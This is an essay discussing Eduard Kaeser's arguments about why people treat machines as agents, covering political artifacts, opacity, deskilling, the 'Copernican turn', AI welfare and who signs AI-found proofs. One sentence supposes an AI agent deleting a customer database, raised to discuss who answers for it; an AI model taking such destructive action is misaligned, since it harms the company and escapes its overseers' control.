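Even if the cause were a lack of bodily experience, the remedy might be a robot with cameras and wheels, which would support the thesis about acquiring intelligence but not the one about living beings. Perceptual errors also don't show a general lack of understanding. A blind person would fail every question that depended on a picture, but might understand thirst, guilt and raincoats perfectly. Faultless perception wouldn't show that anything mattered to the model, either. Testing whether life itself makes a difference would require comparing a living system with a non-living one that had the same senses, freedom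 to move and history of learning.

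## Why people treat machines as agents

### From loose talk to fellow citizens

A driver can say that the satnav "wants" her to turn left without believing that it wants anything. In 2004, Kaeser noted that people had long spoken loosely of automata that "decide", "plan" and "foresee". He thought this way of talking was turning into a way of treating machines, as partners, quasi-persons or even enemies. He repeats the passage almost word for word in his 2025 essay in the Forum für Universität und Gesellschaft booklet.

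In 2004, Kaeser gave an example from his own classroom. Pupils who handed in work late told him that their computer had crashed. He replied that they should have kept a backup disk, and to his surprise they felt unfairly treated. He came to think that they wanted him to judge pupil and computer as a unit and divide the blame between them. He didn't accept the computer as a moral or legal subject, but it had become something people could blame. Blame is harder to assign in larger systems. If an air traffic control system fails and no individual has made a mistake, he asked, is it the fault of the software developers, the airline's executives, the politicians who approved the system, or nobody in particular?

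By 2025 Kaeser was writing that the tool becomes a fellow citizen, and that some robots already have citizens' rights. The best-known case is weak evidence, since Saudi Arabia announced the robot Sophia's citizenship at an investment conference in 2017, largely for publicity. There are better examples in offices. Manz (2025), in *Kollektive Intelligenz*, a presentation on the website of Upper Austria's parliament, charts a path from "assistance system" to "team colleague". The change of name comes with a change in who decides, since in some areas people would at most step in to prevent wrong decisions.

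### Winner's question

Kaeser wants to know how machines themselves can have political power, apart from how politicians use them. He starts from the American political theorist Langdon Winner's 1980 question, "Do artifacts have politics?" Most people then regarded technology as a neutral means to whatever ends its users chose. Winner's most famous counterexample was a set of low bridges over the parkways on Long Island. The planner Robert Moses had supposedly built them so that buses could not pass, which kept poor and black New Yorkers away from the beaches. The sociologist Bernward Joerges objected in 1999 that the parkways were closed to buses anyway. Winner's point does not depend on the story, because a staircase keeps out wheelchair users whatever the architect intended.

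However, an artifact can have politics in Winner's sense without being an agent. A staircase, for example, doesn't decide anything. Kaeser moves rather quickly from one idea to the other. He says the design of X, Instagram and TikTok favours extreme content because such content attracts attention. If so, the design has this effect whether or not anyone thinks of the ranking software as an agent.

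Kaeser mainly takes from Winner the observation that people often change their habits to suit a new technology, although they would reject similar changes if a politician proposed them. Kaeser's example is the smartphone, which changed how people behave without anyone having voted on it. In 2004 he had compared innovations to laws. People are fairly free to refuse a device at first, but they can't easily do without it once work and travel depend on it. He therefore found it misleading to tell critics that they can always switch a device off, because the pattern of behaviour it has produced can't be switched off as quickly.

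One could argue that people chose smartphones by buying them, as they did washing machines, without a public vote. This argument is good when the consequences fall on the buyer, but less convincing when a bank closes its branches because most customers have the app, since the remaining customers never chose that.

### Three kinds of opacity

Kaeser gives three reasons why people also have trouble seeing what they are adapting to. The technical reason is that even designers have little insight into a large neural network. The institutional reason is that companies protect their systems as trade secrets, which he considers the most obvious danger to democracy. He writes that if OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT, its users would be left with nothing. The individual reason is that most users know little about computers or algorithms.

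The institutional problem is smaller for open-weight models, because anyone can download the parameters and run them on their own hardware, and no company can take back a copy. But publishing the parameters doesn't solve the technical problem, since someone who has them all still doesn't know what they do. Users can't understand the models, but most citizens can't follow the tax code either, and they manage because independent experts can. Users' ignorance becomes much more serious when trade secrets prevent experts from examining the models too.

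Kaeser is wary of calls for "algorithmic literacy", which he sees as another way of adapting to machines. He wants people instead to become *technikmündig*, roughly "of age" in dealing with technology, an idea he takes from Kant. The difference is presumably that a literacy course could teach pupils to write good chatbot prompts, while someone who had come of age might decide not to use a chatbot.

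Towards the end of the essay, Kaeser warns against blaming everything on technology. He writes that there is no such thing as "the" technology, only engineers, entrepreneurs and investors who use it for particular purposes. This is hard to reconcile with his earlier plan to treat the machines themselves as political actors. Stalder (2017), in *Algorithmen, die wir brauchen*, avoids the difficulty by using "algorithm" for the whole arrangement of code and institutions in which part of a chain of decisions is automated. If a welfare office's software rejects a claim, Stalder's "algorithm" includes the office, so it is natural to ask who in the office set the threshold.

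### Is the machine's agency a symptom?

Kaeser argues that the agent-like character of artifacts is a symptom of people withdrawing as agents themselves. He says people no longer cultivate mental abilities that democracy needs. In his view, they make themselves stupid by supposing that they can leave the thinking to intelligent technology. He doesn't claim that the technology itself makes them stupid.

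Some evidence suggests that people lose skills in this way. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on doctors at four Polish centres who had started using AI software that marks possible growths during a colonoscopy. In examinations without the software, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 per cent of patients before its introduction and in 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes may explain part of the drop. But the software only highlights spots on a screen, and hardly anyone would call it an agent, so people can apparently withdraw without coming to see the machine as one.

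People also see agency in things to which they have handed over none of their own abilities. In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed 34 students a short film of two triangles and a disc moving about. All but one described the shapes as living beings, usually as people who chased or fought one another. People seem to see agency readily wherever movement looks purposeful, and a chatbot that answers in the first person gives them much more reason to do so.

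Kaeser's 2004 explanation fits this better. He spoke of "techno-animism" and traced the fascination with self-moving things back to the automatic temple doors of Hero of Alexandria. He took this fascination as a sign that people's relation to their tools had always been more intimate than mere use. In the 2025 essay he treats the same tendency as a symptom of something going wrong, which is the clearest change in his view between the two essays. In the years between, he published *Artfremde Subjekte* (2015) and two newspaper essays in 2017, "Auf der Schwelle zum «Maschinozän»" (on the threshold of the "Machinocene") and "Beherrschen uns Algorithmen wirklich?" (do algorithms really rule us?).

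His confidence that people have a choice has changed less. In 2004 he argued that handing abilities to devices is not a zero-sum game, because now that trains and cars have made walking unnecessary, people can walk because they want to. An editorial in the magazine Kultur & Technik (2010) introduced him as one of two contributors asking how individuals and society could responsibly help shape the communications revolution. In 2025 he again asked whether delegation is a zero-sum game, and urged people to think twice before delegating democratic processes to devices.

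AI agents are a harder test for the symptom thesis than chatbots. Engineers use "agent" in a thin sense. In the Forum für Universität und Gesellschaft booklet, the data scientist Sigve Haug describes an agent as something that takes in information from its environment, processes it and acts towards a goal, a definition that a thermostat barely meets. Suppose a company asks an AI agent on Friday evening to find out why its website is slow. By Monday the agent, unsupervised, has read the logs, ruled out the database with a test, traced the fault to a script that resizes images, and rewritten the script. Saying that the agent "decided to look elsewhere" after testing the database helps predict what it would have done if the script had been fine too. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this way of predicting things the intentional stance, and he held that a system whose behaviour we can reliably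 predict in this way really does have beliefs and goals. Many philosophers want more than that, but the agent would have rewritten the script whether or not anyone said it "decided" anything.

The company's withdrawal explains why the machine had a job to do, but not how it managed to do it. Kaeser could reply that the agent acted only because people gave it the task and the passwords. But a manager who gives an employee the same things has withdrawn just as far, and nobody attributes the employee's agency to the manager's idleness.

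The main difference is that the employee can answer for her work. The company can ask her to justify what she did, and dismiss her if she was reckless. When an AI agent deletes the customer database, a person or a company has to answer for it, and they may be tempted to blame the computer, as Kaeser's pupils did. His thesis is much more convincing about this temptation than about what makes a machine an agent.

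### The new Copernican turn

Kaeser's December 2025 collection, *Künstliche Intelligenz und smarte Maschinen*, is subtitled "critical essays on the new Copernican turn". Schwabe Verlag's *Künstliche Intelligenz verspricht, die Welt zu verändern* (2025) explains the phrase in describing the book. Humans have traditionally claimed the central perspective when they ask what a human being is. Treating smart machines as equals, and "naturalising" them as a state naturalises foreigners, would reverse this. People would get to know themselves in the mirror of their artifacts, much as they came to a new understanding of themselves after Copernicus. Kaeser had already made a similar comparison in 2004, when he wrote that the telescope had carried human sight into the depths of the cosmos and also turned it back on humans, who had to think about their new place there.

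Marcus Moser also begins with Copernicus when he calls AI a fourth humiliation of humankind, but he is thinking of a loss of rank. Machines now rival people at complex thinking, creativity and decision-making, which had seemed exclusively human. This may not belong in Freud's series, because Copernicus and Darwin discovered things that had always been true of humans, whereas people can also be proud of building a machine that outdoes them. Nobody felt humiliated when cranes could lift more than people. The rivalry mainly hurts those who thought human worth depends on being the cleverest.

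Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, expects a different blow. Koch (2026) quotes him in *Kooperieren mit KI-Agenten* as saying that people are huge analogy machines, although most have believed they think with something like logic. That would be a discovery about people, so it is closer to Freud's three blows and to the mirror in the publisher's description. But the success of artificial networks alone can't establish it, because brains may work differently.

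According to Schwabe Verlag, Kaeser also exposes the appeal of ascribing consciousness to machines. The cognitive scientist Frank Jäkel makes the related complaint in TU Darmstadt's *New book on AI capabilities by Frank Jäkel* (2025) that people are too quick to credit machines with human intelligence, and so miss the real opportunities and risks. Both may be right about the temptation, but explaining why people are tempted to believe something doesn't show that it is false. For example, a dog's big eyes and whimper make it easy to believe that the dog is in pain, and that belief is often correct.

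The better arguments for taking machine consciousness seriously are based on how a system works rather than how human it sounds. In *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues argued that there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will be conscious in the near future. They drew on scientific theories that tie consciousness to particular functions, such as tracking one's own attention, which engineers might build on purpose or by accident. They also argued, more controversially, that a system able to set and pursue its own goals might deserve moral consideration even if it felt nothing. The first argument fails if consciousness requires a living body, but nobody has shown that it does. A mistake either way could do harm, because people might sacrifice their own interests for machines that feel nothing, or mistreat enormous numbers of machines that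 do feel.

### Who signs the proof

Mathematicians have to put names on their papers, so they can't wait for philosophers to settle what an agent is. If an AI model finds a proof by itself, and a mathematician checks it and writes the paper, she could sign it alone, list the model as an author, or let the company that built the model sign instead.

An author's name usually identifies both who had the ideas and who will answer for mistakes. With AI, these can be different parties. If the mathematician signed as sole author, she would be taking credit for an idea she didn't have. Putting the model's name on the paper would avoid this, but nobody can hold a model to account if the paper is wrong. The journal *Nature* refused to accept language models as authors in 2023 for this reason. A company can answer for a paper, though its name doesn't show which employees did what. Lean can do some of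 the checking, but somebody still has to make sure that the theorem typed into it is the one mathematicians had in mind.

The literary scholar Hannes Bajohr, whose lecture is summarised in the Forum für Universität und Gesellschaft booklet, regards authorship as a matter of social recognition. In his view, an AI can generate texts but can't establish itself as an author, and art remains human as long as humans decide what counts as art. If he is right, studying the software can't settle who should sign the proof. But his view protects human authorship less than he suggests, because people could decide to recognise a machine as an author.

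If Kaeser's thesis is right, the model's name on the paper is a symptom of mathematicians withdrawing. That may sometimes be true, for instance if they accept a proof that Lean has checked and never ask why it works. But a mathematician who spends a month finding out why hasn't withdrawn, whoever signed the paper. Kaeser's remark about consent fits the case better. He writes that by the time we vote on whether we want to play the game, we are already playing it. Mathematicians would be in that position if they came to rely on AI for proofs before agreeing on who should sign them.
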